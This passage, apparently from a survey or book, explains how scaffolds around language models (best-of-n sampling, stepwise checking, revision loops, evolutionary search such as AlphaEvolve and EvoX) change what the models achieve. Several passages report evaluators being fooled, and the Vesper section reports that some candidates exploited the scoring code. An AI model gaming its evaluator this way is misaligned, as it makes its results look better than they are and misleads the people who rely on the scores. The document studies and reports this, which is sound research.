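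Adding judges has limited benefit because judges often make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers on the mathematics set fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote over nine judge calls on that set raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than that of right ones, and left final accuracy almost unchanged. The judges' errors were more varied on the science questions, where using nine calls instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

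A fixed evaluator can also become less reliable as models improve. On a standard set of short programming tasks, the original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which tests that catch crude errors are more likely to miss.

The gap between generating and selecting persists in recent work with trained evaluators. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised coverage on a set of hard problems from 60 to 69 per cent, but the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at 38 per cent. The gap closes only where checking is nearly perfect, as with a proof checker. Program tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different verdicts on the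 same code, and that 35 of 122 competitive programming problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

### How far selection moves the output

Many tasks have better and worse answers, with no sharp line between right and wrong. A loop can then use best-of-n, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. A standard measure of how far this moves the output away from the bare model's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer the loop might return, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the loop makes it than the bare model does, and average over the answers the loop returns. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n, the figure usually quoted is

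ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Let each possible answer have a rank *u*, the share of the model's answers that score no higher, so that the rank of a single draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws ranks below a given *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Its density is therefore *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection makes an answer at rank *u* more likely. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's own distribution is the average logarithm of this factor over the best of *n* draws. This equals ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*, which is −1/*n*, so the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is 1.4 nats for ten draws, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand.

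The derivation assumes independent draws, no ties in the scores, and no single answer so common that the draws are likely to repeat it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had given as an exact equality, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. As *n* grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula also overestimates the divergence when an evaluator only passes or fails answers. With *p* at 1 per cent and 500 attempts, it gives 5.2 nats, while the true figure is about 4.5, because the loop cannot improve on a passing answer.

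The bound grows by less than one bit each time the number of attempts doubles, so shifting the output further by selecting among finished answers soon takes a lot of compute. A few nats can still matter a great deal, since 4.5 were enough to make a one-in-a-hundred answer nearly certain. Selection also moves the output towards whatever the evaluator rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

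### Checking the steps

Much of that computation is needed because the loop waits until an answer is finished before checking it. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024. A loop that checks only complete solutions therefore needs about 10,240 step attempts on average. If the loop can check each step and retry it until it is right, each step takes two attempts on average, and the whole solution takes about 20.

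This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, that the check is never wrong, and that every right step leaves a way to finish. The two kinds of checking error have very different effects. A check that rejects half of the right steps doubles the work to about 40 attempts. With a check that instead accepts 10 per cent of the wrong steps, an accepted step is right 10 times in 11, and all ten steps are right only 39 per cent of the time. If a perfect check at the end rejects the failed runs, the loop needs 2.6 complete runs on average, or about 47 step attempts, which is still far fewer than 10,240.

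Correlated errors do more damage than independent ones. If the model misunderstands step seven, it may get that step wrong every time, and the loop will retry it until the budget runs out. The check at least shows which step is failing.

Partial work is often harder to check well than finished work. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows formally that a verifier of completed outputs does not necessarily help in choosing between intermediate steps. For example, a test suite can check a finished program, but it cannot show whether the approach in a half-written one will work. A proof checker can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, but a valid line may not help complete the proof.

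*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of step-by-step checking. It used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which partial work is easy to judge. The player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The scaffold split each game into three equations. At each step, GPT-4 proposed possible next equations and, in separate calls, rated each resulting position as sure, maybe or impossible. The scaffold then kept the five best positions and repeated the process. This solved 74 per cent of 100 fairly hard games, and keeping only one position at each step still solved 45 per cent. When GPT-4 wrote out all its reasoning in one go, it solved 4 per cent, and about 60 per cent of its attempts had already failed by the first equation.

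Part of the improvement came from making many attempts. GPT-4 solved 49 per cent of games when it had 100 written-out attempts at each and a game counted as solved if any attempt was right. The coverage formula would have predicted 98 per cent from a success rate of 4 per cent per attempt, and the gap is another sign of how unevenly difficulty is spread. The tree search also used many calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts it at about 70 positions per game with four calls for each, or roughly 280 short calls. Even so, the tree search scored 25 points higher than the 100-attempt baseline, which assumed perfect selection of the right answers.

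### Feedback and revision

Sampling and selection pick from the model's existing distribution of answers, whereas feedback changes that distribution by giving the next call new information. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares revision to local debugging. Revision concentrates effort on one draft instead of developing several, so a mistaken assumption can survive many rounds even as the wording improves.

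*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an influential early system, had the model write a short diagnosis after each failed trial and added up to three of these diagnoses to the prompt for the next trial. On household tasks in a text-based game, the system completed 130 of 134 within 12 trials, whereas an agent that started again without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven. On questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, reflection fixed many of the initial failures and plain retries fixed none. But the scaffold checked each answer against the official one and gave the model the result, which few users could do because they would already need to know the answer.

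Comparing a loop with a single attempt also mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of extra attempts, which help even without feedback. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) used a placebo-style control to separate the two. Small coding models from the Qwen family attempted 378 short programming tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. Verma varied what the retry prompt added to the original task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

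| Added to the retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher when it retried with test output than on a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than when it simply tried again. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the prompt included the failed program, between 33 and 68 per cent of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14 per cent of fresh attempts. The loss was largest for the models with the worst first attempts and had almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters. The test output itself made no measurable difference at any model size.

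Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, found a similar result on mathematics questions. None of seven methods, including self-criticism and debate between copies of a model, reliably beat majority voting that used the same number of tokens. Reflexion never ran its retry step with the smallest model, because that model marked its own answer correct on every question. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), repeated self-revision added no new information after the first pass.

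These results are strong evidence against asking a small model to criticise itself. They are weaker evidence about the agents that programmers now use, which are far more capable and work on tasks too long to restart from scratch. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each run allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens and up to 999 submissions. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each submission was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Being able to resubmit improved scores on all five main benchmarks. Knowing whether a submission was correct mattered most on very hard academic questions and large software repairs.

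Loops with precise outside feedback can greatly improve a model's output. The system in *ATLAS* (2026) translates compiled machine code back into the intermediate language that compilers use. When run, 56.9 per cent of its first drafts behaved correctly, and five rounds of feedback raised this to 94.5 per cent. Two more rounds added only half a percentage point. However, these results are compared with a single draft, and five fresh drafts would also have done better than one. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), a loop of checking and rewriting solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three different models. The evaluator was also a language model, so self-checking can work when the model is good enough at it.

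Yang and colleagues give a simple condition for when revision pays. Let *p* be the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*,

which is positive when *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *d*). If revision corrects 20 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones, it helps a model that starts below 80 per cent and hurts one that starts above. At 60 per cent the gain is 5 points, and at 90 per cent the loss is 2.5. Reliable feedback helps mainly by keeping *d* small, since a loop that stops when the tests pass leaves right answers alone. In their own trials, revision raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 76.7 to 80.0 per cent in mathematics, but periodic self-review lowered its score on tasks in simulated phone and web apps from 48.7 to 34.4.

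### Memory that outlasts a call

Reflexion's three diagnoses are a small example of memory. The model's weights did not change between trials, so anything it learned from a failure had to be in the text the scaffold kept. In an ablation on the Wikipedia questions, Shinn and colleagues compared storing only the last failed attempt with storing both the attempt and a written reflection on it. Adding the reflection raised the score by 8 points, which suggests that what a scaffold keeps matters as well as how much.

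In long tasks, memory mainly keeps the work going. When the context in McFadyen and colleagues' runs passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model, so a run could use many times more text than fits in one call. A summary can, however, omit a detail that the model needs later. Every run had this feature, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from it.

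External memory also expands what a language model can compute in principle. A deterministic language model that reads a prompt of limited length can receive only finitely many prompts, which makes it equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine cannot, for example, check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets is balanced. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that adding an external memory removes this limit and makes the model computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any algorithm given enough time and storage.

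The proof uses Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B with no further training. The memory is a dictionary that links names to stored strings. In each cycle, a simple program fetches the next prompt from the dictionary, fills in any stored values it mentions, sends it to the model, and stores the values that the model's output assigns, including the prompt to use next. Schuurmans kept this program too weak to be computationally universal on its own, so that the result would not follow from the program's code alone.

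Schuurmans then wrote prompts that imitate a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, its current state and the symbol under its head determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one place left or right, and which state it enters next. One of the 15 states acts the same whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 different cases. He ran the model on all 29 with sampling randomness set to zero and got the right output each time. Since every computation is a sequence of these cases, the system can in principle run any program.

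We can infer very little from the result about how strong such a system is in practice. The 29 cases are short, and a clerk who followed them with a pencil and enough paper would be just as universal without understanding anything about the computation. The proof doesn't use the model's knowledge of chemistry or law. Somebody must also supply the program to run, and universality doesn't help them find a good one. The machine is slow too, because even a simple sum takes a very large number of steps, each of which requires a full call to a 540-billion-parameter network.

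Errors also accumulate over so many calls, which makes the method less reliable. Schuurmans reports that the behaviour was brittle, that some other models failed, and that he could not get reliable results from prompts with an "else" branch. Later models handle such prompts easily. But ordinary computers were already universal, and an agent that can write and run code can perform the same class of computations far more efficiently.

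### Tools that act and observe

That agent's advantage comes from a tool. The tool performs operations that a model does badly or slowly, such as exact arithmetic on long numbers, and lets the system observe the results instead of guessing them.

Yang and colleagues measured the value of observation with saved answers to 100 programming problems. Each of five models had written three programs per problem, making 500 cases. When the same model read the three programs and named the best, 376 of the submissions were correct. When a few lines of code instead ran the programs on the problem's example inputs and picked the one that passed the most, 453 were correct, and this cost less because it needed no further model call. The model's poor judgement explains only part of this gap. In many cases its choice was missing or unusable, so the scaffold submitted nothing. Falling back on the first available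 program in those cases recovers 61 correct submissions, bringing the total to 437. A single attempt scored 419, so sampling three programs and letting the model choose appears worse than a single attempt without this rule, but is better with it.

Tool use also changes the world, which makes some of the earlier methods harder to use. Repeated sampling needs a fresh start for every attempt. A developer can give a coding agent a hundred copies of a project and keep the best result, but cannot take back emails the agent has sent to a customer. In Yang and colleagues' app tasks, the loop could therefore only compare plans before carrying one out. Choosing among four plans raised Flash's score from 48.7 to 50.6 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.5 per cent without this help.

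McFadyen and colleagues found a related pattern in stronger models when they compared one long run with several shorter ones that used the same total tokens. Splitting the budget worked best on questions with no lasting environment, and worst on tasks where the agent worked in one. Each new run in such an environment has to rediscover the files and loses the last run's partial work. Larger budgets helped considerably on command-line tasks, research-level mathematics and cybersecurity, and newer models generally reached higher scores with them. A test that cuts an agent off early may therefore miss much of what it can do.

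### Dividing the work among calls

A scaffold can also split a task across different calls. This keeps each prompt short and lets the scaffold check partial results, as in the ten-step example. The calls can also play different roles. In *Tree of Thoughts*, GPT-4 was both the proposer and the judge, in separate calls that did not share their reasoning.

A designer whose scaffold runs many agents must decide how much they should communicate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three arrangements of up to 100 agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using a 27-billion-parameter model. The agents worked alone, in one large team, or in ten separate teams of ten, and the scaffold kept the best result. The 12 tasks included writing fast code for graphics chips, formal proofs and software exploits, and all had an automatic evaluator. Teams of ten beat agents working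 alone on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat the team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested the larger team. At equal dollar cost, teams of ten also beat a frontier model on half of the tasks.

Best-of-n selection benefits from both a high average and variation between attempts. As an invented example, suppose lone agents average 50 points, teams of ten average 62 and a team of a hundred averages 70, with scores in each case following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 lone agents will score about 75, because the highest of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten teams will score about 77. The team of a hundred makes only one attempt, so it will score about 70. Collaboration raises the average, but merging everyone into one team gives up the benefit of selection.

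Dividing a task into stages also adds points of failure. When Yang and colleagues had models draft plans, choose one and execute it, one of the weaker models broke off or garbled a stage in 117 of 160 app tasks, and another did so in 159. Those runs show only that the models could not follow the protocol, not whether comparing plans is a good idea.

### Does a loop make the model a direct optimiser?

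AI safety researchers distinguish two ways of arriving at a good output. A direct optimiser searches, at the time of use, for an output that scores well on an objective. For example, a chess program examines thousands of lines of play before each move and plays better the longer it searches. An amortised optimiser has learned a mapping from situations to good outputs, so it answers quickly without searching, like a chess player who glances at the board and moves on instinct. It is called amortised because the computation spent on training is spread over many later uses. The two types fail differently because a direct optimiser with enough computing power may find a solution unlike anything seen before, whereas an amortised one depends on how well its training generalises to the case at hand.

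AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines amortised and direct optimisation. One trained network suggests promising moves and another estimates who is winning. Both are amortised. A tree search then follows the suggested moves several turns ahead and uses the estimates to choose between them, which is direct optimisation. The networks narrow a search that would otherwise have too many possibilities to cover, and the search lets the program look ahead instead of playing the first move suggested.

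A language model with best-of-n and a proof checker has much the same structure. The model generates candidate proofs, and the loop searches them for one that passes the checker. Replacing the checker changes the search's objective without changing the model. By the definition above, the whole system does optimise directly.

One objection is that the search never gets far from the model's own distribution. Best-of-n with a thousand attempts shifts the output distribution by at most 5.9 nats, and an answer that the model would write once in a billion attempts remains practically out of reach. AlphaGo had an advantage because the rules of Go determine every legal move and the winner of a finished game. In most language tasks, nobody can list the possible answers or score them perfectly. On this view, best-of-n is closer to choosing carefully among the model's first guesses than to working out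 a problem.

The objection is right about selection among finished answers, but it is much weaker when a loop can check partial work. If a solution needs forty steps and the model gets each right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a trillion tries. A loop that reliably checks each step and retries it until it passes needs only about 80 step attempts. The bound of ln *n* applies to choosing once from *n* complete answers, so a loop that selects at every step can far exceed it. Feedback helps further, because an error message can make a previously very improbable answer likely. Loops that modify their best results and try again, such as evolutionary program search, combine stepwise selection with feedback.

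However, a loop need not search. An agent that always carries out the first action its model proposes considers no alternatives, but it can still be an optimiser in Flint's sense because it observes the result and corrects its course, much as a thermostat does. The repair job on the median function was a very narrow search, since it tried one edit at a time and discarded those that failed the tests.

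A loop can turn an amortised optimiser into part of a direct one. How far it does so depends on how many alternatives it considers, how early it can reject bad ones, and how good its evaluator is. If the evaluator is another language model, the objective is itself a learned mapping, and the ceiling on selection also applies to the search. Training can also turn direct optimisation into amortised optimisation. Beirami and colleagues cite several projects that train a model to imitate its own best-of-*n* output, so that a single call gives roughly what previously took *n* calls.

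## How does a language model search when a loop selects among its outputs?

In evolutionary program search, a scaffold keeps a collection of candidate solutions, prompts a language model to improve some of the best ones, scores the results and repeats, sometimes thousands of times. The method has produced new mathematical constructions and faster software, and researchers have since applied it to search strategies and to scaffolds themselves. They can also use it to test whether the model that gives the best single answers works best in a loop.

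### One round of the search

Several projects test their loops on the puzzle of packing 26 circles into a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An obvious answer is to arrange 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fit the 26th into a gap between four of them. The 26th circle then has a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.0414, which brings the total to about 2.5414. The best packing people had found before anyone used language models on the puzzle totals 2.634.

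An evolutionary loop could start from a short program that prints this grid and work like this:

```
population = starting programs and their scores
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = choose(population)
    child = model(task + parents + their scores)
    score = evaluate(child)
    population = population + (child, score)
    drop the weakest if the population is too large
return the best program found
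```

The loop favours high-scoring parents. The model reads the parents and writes a changed version, the child. The evaluator runs the child, checks that the circles stay inside the square and do not overlap, and adds up the radii. A child that fails the check gets no credit, while one that scores well may become a parent in a later round.

Older evolutionary programs made random changes, such as replacing one branch of a program with a random new one. A language model can instead write a change that plausibly helps, because its prompt includes the parent, the task and the scores. The loop also builds on its successes, so once a child scores 2.60, later calls can start from that child. A loop that checks each step builds on its successes too, but best-of-n does not.

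A loop that builds on its successes may never try a different kind of solution if an early leader supplies all the parents. Many loops therefore use islands, which are separate populations that evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange their best members. Some also archive the best candidate of each type, even if the type as a whole scores poorly.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, made the method widely known. It found new results on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three are in a line. Lines may wrap around the edges. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as the first time a language model helped to discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem by writing code.

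FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, and its evaluator had to finish within about 20 minutes. It used small language models, did not benefit from larger ones, and needed millions of samples. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and typically needs only thousands of samples (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It also performs better with stronger models.

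A user of AlphaEvolve provides a description of the problem, an evaluator and a starting program with the editable parts marked. Each prompt includes several earlier programs, usually with their scores. The model normally replies with edits in a find-and-replace format, although it can rewrite short programs completely. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. Evaluating one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, so the loop can begin with easy tests and send only promising candidates on to harder ones.

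Users also choose what to evolve. A candidate can be the answer itself, a function that constructs the answer, or a program that searches for it. With the third option, the language model in the circle puzzle writes a numerical optimiser that adjusts the circles, so a second search runs inside the first. Novikov and colleagues suspect that short constructing functions work best for highly symmetric answers and tailored search programs work best for the others.

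AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. One improvement concerned how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve also found a better scheduling rule for Google's data centres and a simpler circuit for its chips.

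Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a summary of the system's first year, covers a wider range of uses. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans the flow of power through electricity grids, so that it found workable solutions more than 88 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent. It also cut a DNA-reading model's errors by 30 per cent and suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. In two days it found better rules for managing a computer's cache, which had previously taken people months. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release to Google Cloud customers, and the general release followed in July 2026. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

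All these tasks have an evaluator that a computer can run automatically. For this reason, Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments. In their summary, people define what to look for and AlphaEvolve works out how to get it. Defining what to look for can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Counting only the model calls therefore leaves out much of the work behind a discovery.

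For some problems, a formal proof can provide an exact check. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (November 2026) paired teams of agents with formal verification to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion energy. But this approach need not keep a population or choose parents, so its success would not by itself show that evolutionary search works.

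### Which models search well?

Results from complete systems cannot show how much the choice of model matters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, kept the loop the same and changed only the model. They tested 15 models on eight tasks in four groups:

- finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities
- writing prompts that make another model summarise or simplify text well
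- finding equations that fit data from two simulated oscillators
- writing rules for packing items into as few bins as possible, on two datasets

For each task, every model started from the same population. The loop drew parents from the top fifth of the population, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, and asked the model for a better candidate. Each run lasted 30 generations, usually with ten new candidates in each, and every model did each task twice. In total, the runs produced about 72,000 candidates and cost about $500.

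Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model did without the loop. They took the best of 12 answers, so the scores for "one-shot ability" are slightly higher than a single answer would usually get. The table gives average scores for seven of the models, scaled from 0 to 100 based on the range of results on each task.

| Model | Best of 12 answers, no loop | After 30 generations |
|---|---|---|
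| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 75.3 |
| Magistral Small | 44.3 | 70.4 |
| Mistral 24B Instruct | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 34.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 59.3 |

Models with higher one-shot ability generally finished higher, but there were large exceptions. Magistral Small and Mistral 24B Instruct started within 2 points of each other and finished 11 points apart. Mistral 24B Instruct had the highest final score of all 15 models, although six had beaten it without the loop. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first generation, but four models had overtaken it by the end.

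To explain the differences, Zhang and colleagues counted breakthroughs, meaning generations that improved on the best score so far. The rate of breakthroughs explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as one-shot ability did. The strongest runs made frequent small improvements instead of a few big jumps followed by long plateaus. Novelty, measured as a candidate's distance from the most similar earlier one, explained almost none of the variation.

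The breakthrough result follows partly from how it is measured, because a run can only finish with a high score by improving on its starting population. It is not completely circular, since one large jump could achieve as much as twenty small steps. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a child beat the parents in its prompt. Models that made larger changes to the parents tended to finish lower, but this effect disappeared once the analysis included this more local measure. Large changes therefore seem to do harm mainly because they improve on the parents less often. Even this analysis explained only 37 per cent of the variation, so much of what makes a model good at searching remains unknown.

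For three tasks, Zhang and colleagues paired models that had similar one-shot ability but differed in how reliably they improved on parents, then had the weaker improver write a growing share of the children. Final scores fell steadily as that share grew on the 60-city routes and the bin packing, while the effect on prompt writing was smaller and less consistent. This is some evidence that the ability to refine affects final scores, but swapping models also changes other things, such as style of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate that ability.

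Novelty did make a breakthrough more likely under one condition, when the other candidates in the generation stayed close together. On the 60-city routes, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B Instruct had similar one-shot ability, but Gemini's routes gradually gathered in one region of the space of possible routes and kept improving, while Mistral's kept changing without getting much better.

Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones are far more capable. They also answered in single calls, whereas a current agent can test and debug a candidate before submitting it. The exact ranking is therefore of little use for choosing a model today. The finding that one-shot scores are an incomplete guide is more likely to hold, because writing a good answer from scratch is a different task from improving a given one.

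### What happens without selection?

A model that makes small, sensible changes may keep returning to the same few forms. This is hard to detect in an ordinary search because selection also narrows the population. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection by accepting every valid change, whether or not it improved the program. They gave a model a program, asked for a changed version, then asked it to change that version, and continued for 300 steps.

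The programs controlled an agent on a grid, using a tiny language with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead". Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct programs and distinct structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details, such as turning left instead of right.

Their main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs, which gave 150 chains. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps. The median was about 10. The older method of making random changes, run from the same starting programs, produced about 143 structures and 270 distinct programs per chain, so the tiny language allowed many more structures than the model usually produced. Many of the model's chains ended in short cycles, and one spent most of its 300 steps alternating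 between two programs.

The wording of the prompt made a big difference. When the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", chains averaged 140 structures, about as many as with random changes. When it asked for a program "with a small mutation applied", they averaged 1.7. Asking for a small mutation discourages restructuring at any one step, but 300 small mutations could still have added up to something new. Similar-looking prompts sometimes gave very different results, so designers can't easily predict which wording will keep a search producing new structures.

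Variety also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning, and both produced more varied programs with it. But this comparison used only one chain for each combination of model and prompt. The study also didn't measure whether the programs were useful. Random changes produce many new forms, but most of them may be useless for any task.

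### How the work divides between model and loop

Zhang and colleagues found that successful searches narrow, while Gurkan and colleagues present narrowing as a problem. Both can be right, because whether narrowing helps depends on what the search narrows around. Selection can narrow a search around candidates that score well, but without it the search narrows around forms that the model tends to write, and nothing in the process ensures that those are good.

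This suggests that the model supplies changes with a reasonable chance of working, while the loop directs the search through scores and preserves past gains through the population. The loop probably also has to supply some of the variety, for example by using islands, choosing unusual parents or varying the prompt. It is still unclear how selection interacts with a model's tendencies, because neither study tested the same model with and without selection.

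Searches by OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, got stuck on the circle puzzle. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports that its best score with GPT-5.2-Codex was 2.54142. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 2.5414 in separate experiments, with both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These scores match, to every printed digit, the total for the obvious five-by-five grid with a small circle in one gap, so the searches almost certainly ended there, in one case after about 1,500 candidates. No circle in that grid can grow unless others move or shrink, so changing one circle at a time does not help. EvoX reached 2.6359 by starting from a hexagonal arrangement and letting a numerical optimiser adjust it.

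Ishibashi and colleagues made progress on the same puzzle by putting more work into each candidate. Their scaffold, Vesper, replaces the single model call with a coding agent that can read files, run its program and fix errors before submitting it. They gave Vesper and OpenEvolve the same model and the same limit of 40 million tokens.

| Scaffold and model | Candidates | Best total of radii | Cost |
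|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | 2.54142 | $245 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | 2.63599 | $391 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 1,487 | 2.48092 | $27 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 110 | 2.63586 | $42 |

Vesper produced far fewer candidates but beat the best human packing with both models. The Vesper figures come from runs without a filter for reward hacking, and for GPT-5.2-Codex they exclude candidates that exploited the scoring code. In another test, Ishibashi and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with the standard GPT-5.2 at about the same cost as the more expensive Vesper runs. OpenEvolve produced 4,239 candidates but did not match Vesper's results.

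The agent is the most likely reason for the improvement, because it can test and correct one candidate several times. The comparison does not prove this, since the scaffolds differ in other ways and each setting had only two runs on a single puzzle. Still, this explanation fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that reliable improvements matter more than the number of different ideas.

### When the loop changes its own search strategy

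In the systems described so far, people decide in advance how the loop chooses parents and what kind of change it requests. These rules are also code and text, so a language model can rewrite them. STOP, an early attempt by Zelikman and colleagues (2023), began with a short program that prompted GPT-4 for several improved versions of a piece of code and returned the version that scored best. The researchers then had the program improve its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, applied the idea to whole coding agents. It kept an archive of agents that edited their own code, and it tested each new version on programming tasks. Neither project changed the language models' weights.

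EvoX improves its search strategy during a run. An inner loop evolves solutions in the usual way. The strategy determines which parents the model sees, which other candidates the prompt includes as inspiration, and whether the prompt asks for a small refinement, a new structure or any change at all. An outer loop checks progress after each window of *W* candidates, normally a tenth of the budget. If the best score has risen from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the strategy earns

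*J* = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × log(1 + *s*₀) / √*W*.

The logarithm gives more weight to gains from a high starting score, where further progress is usually harder. If the gain over the window is too small, a language model writes a new strategy. The model's prompt includes a summary of the current population and information on how earlier strategies performed. The loop keeps all existing solutions when it switches strategies.

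One run shows how this can help. The task was to write a program that removes noise from a changing signal without smoothing away real movements or reacting too late. With a fixed strategy of choosing parent programs at random, the score rose from 0.499 to 0.530 and then stopped, because the model kept adjusting simple moving averages. EvoX started with the same strategy. After 20 candidates it switched to refining the single best program, which did not help, since that program was also a moving average. After 40 it began to combine programs with different strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter with a faster one, and the score soon rose by 0.119. A later request for new structures added 0.056, and final refinement added 0.022. EvoX finished 34 per cent above the fixed strategy.

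Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 tasks. On 172 open-ended programming problems, each with a budget of 100 candidates, EvoX's median score was 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the best of three rival systems. On one geometry problem, EvoX passed a target score for less than $1 in model calls, while OpenEvolve, a rival, needed $15.40. GEPA, another rival, also passed the target for under $1 but stopped improving earlier.

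The search strategy does not always need to change. With Gemini 3 Pro, choosing parents at random was enough for large improvements on a task about the cost of moving data between clouds. EvoX also keeps the evaluator, the model's weights, the formula for *J* and the rule for when to change strategy fixed.

### When the candidate is a scaffold

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, search for a better scaffold. Let *M* be a fixed language model, *H* a scaffold, *x* a task and *r* the score of the resulting run τ. The aim is to find

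*H*\* = the *H* with the highest average *r*(τ, *x*) when *M* runs inside it.

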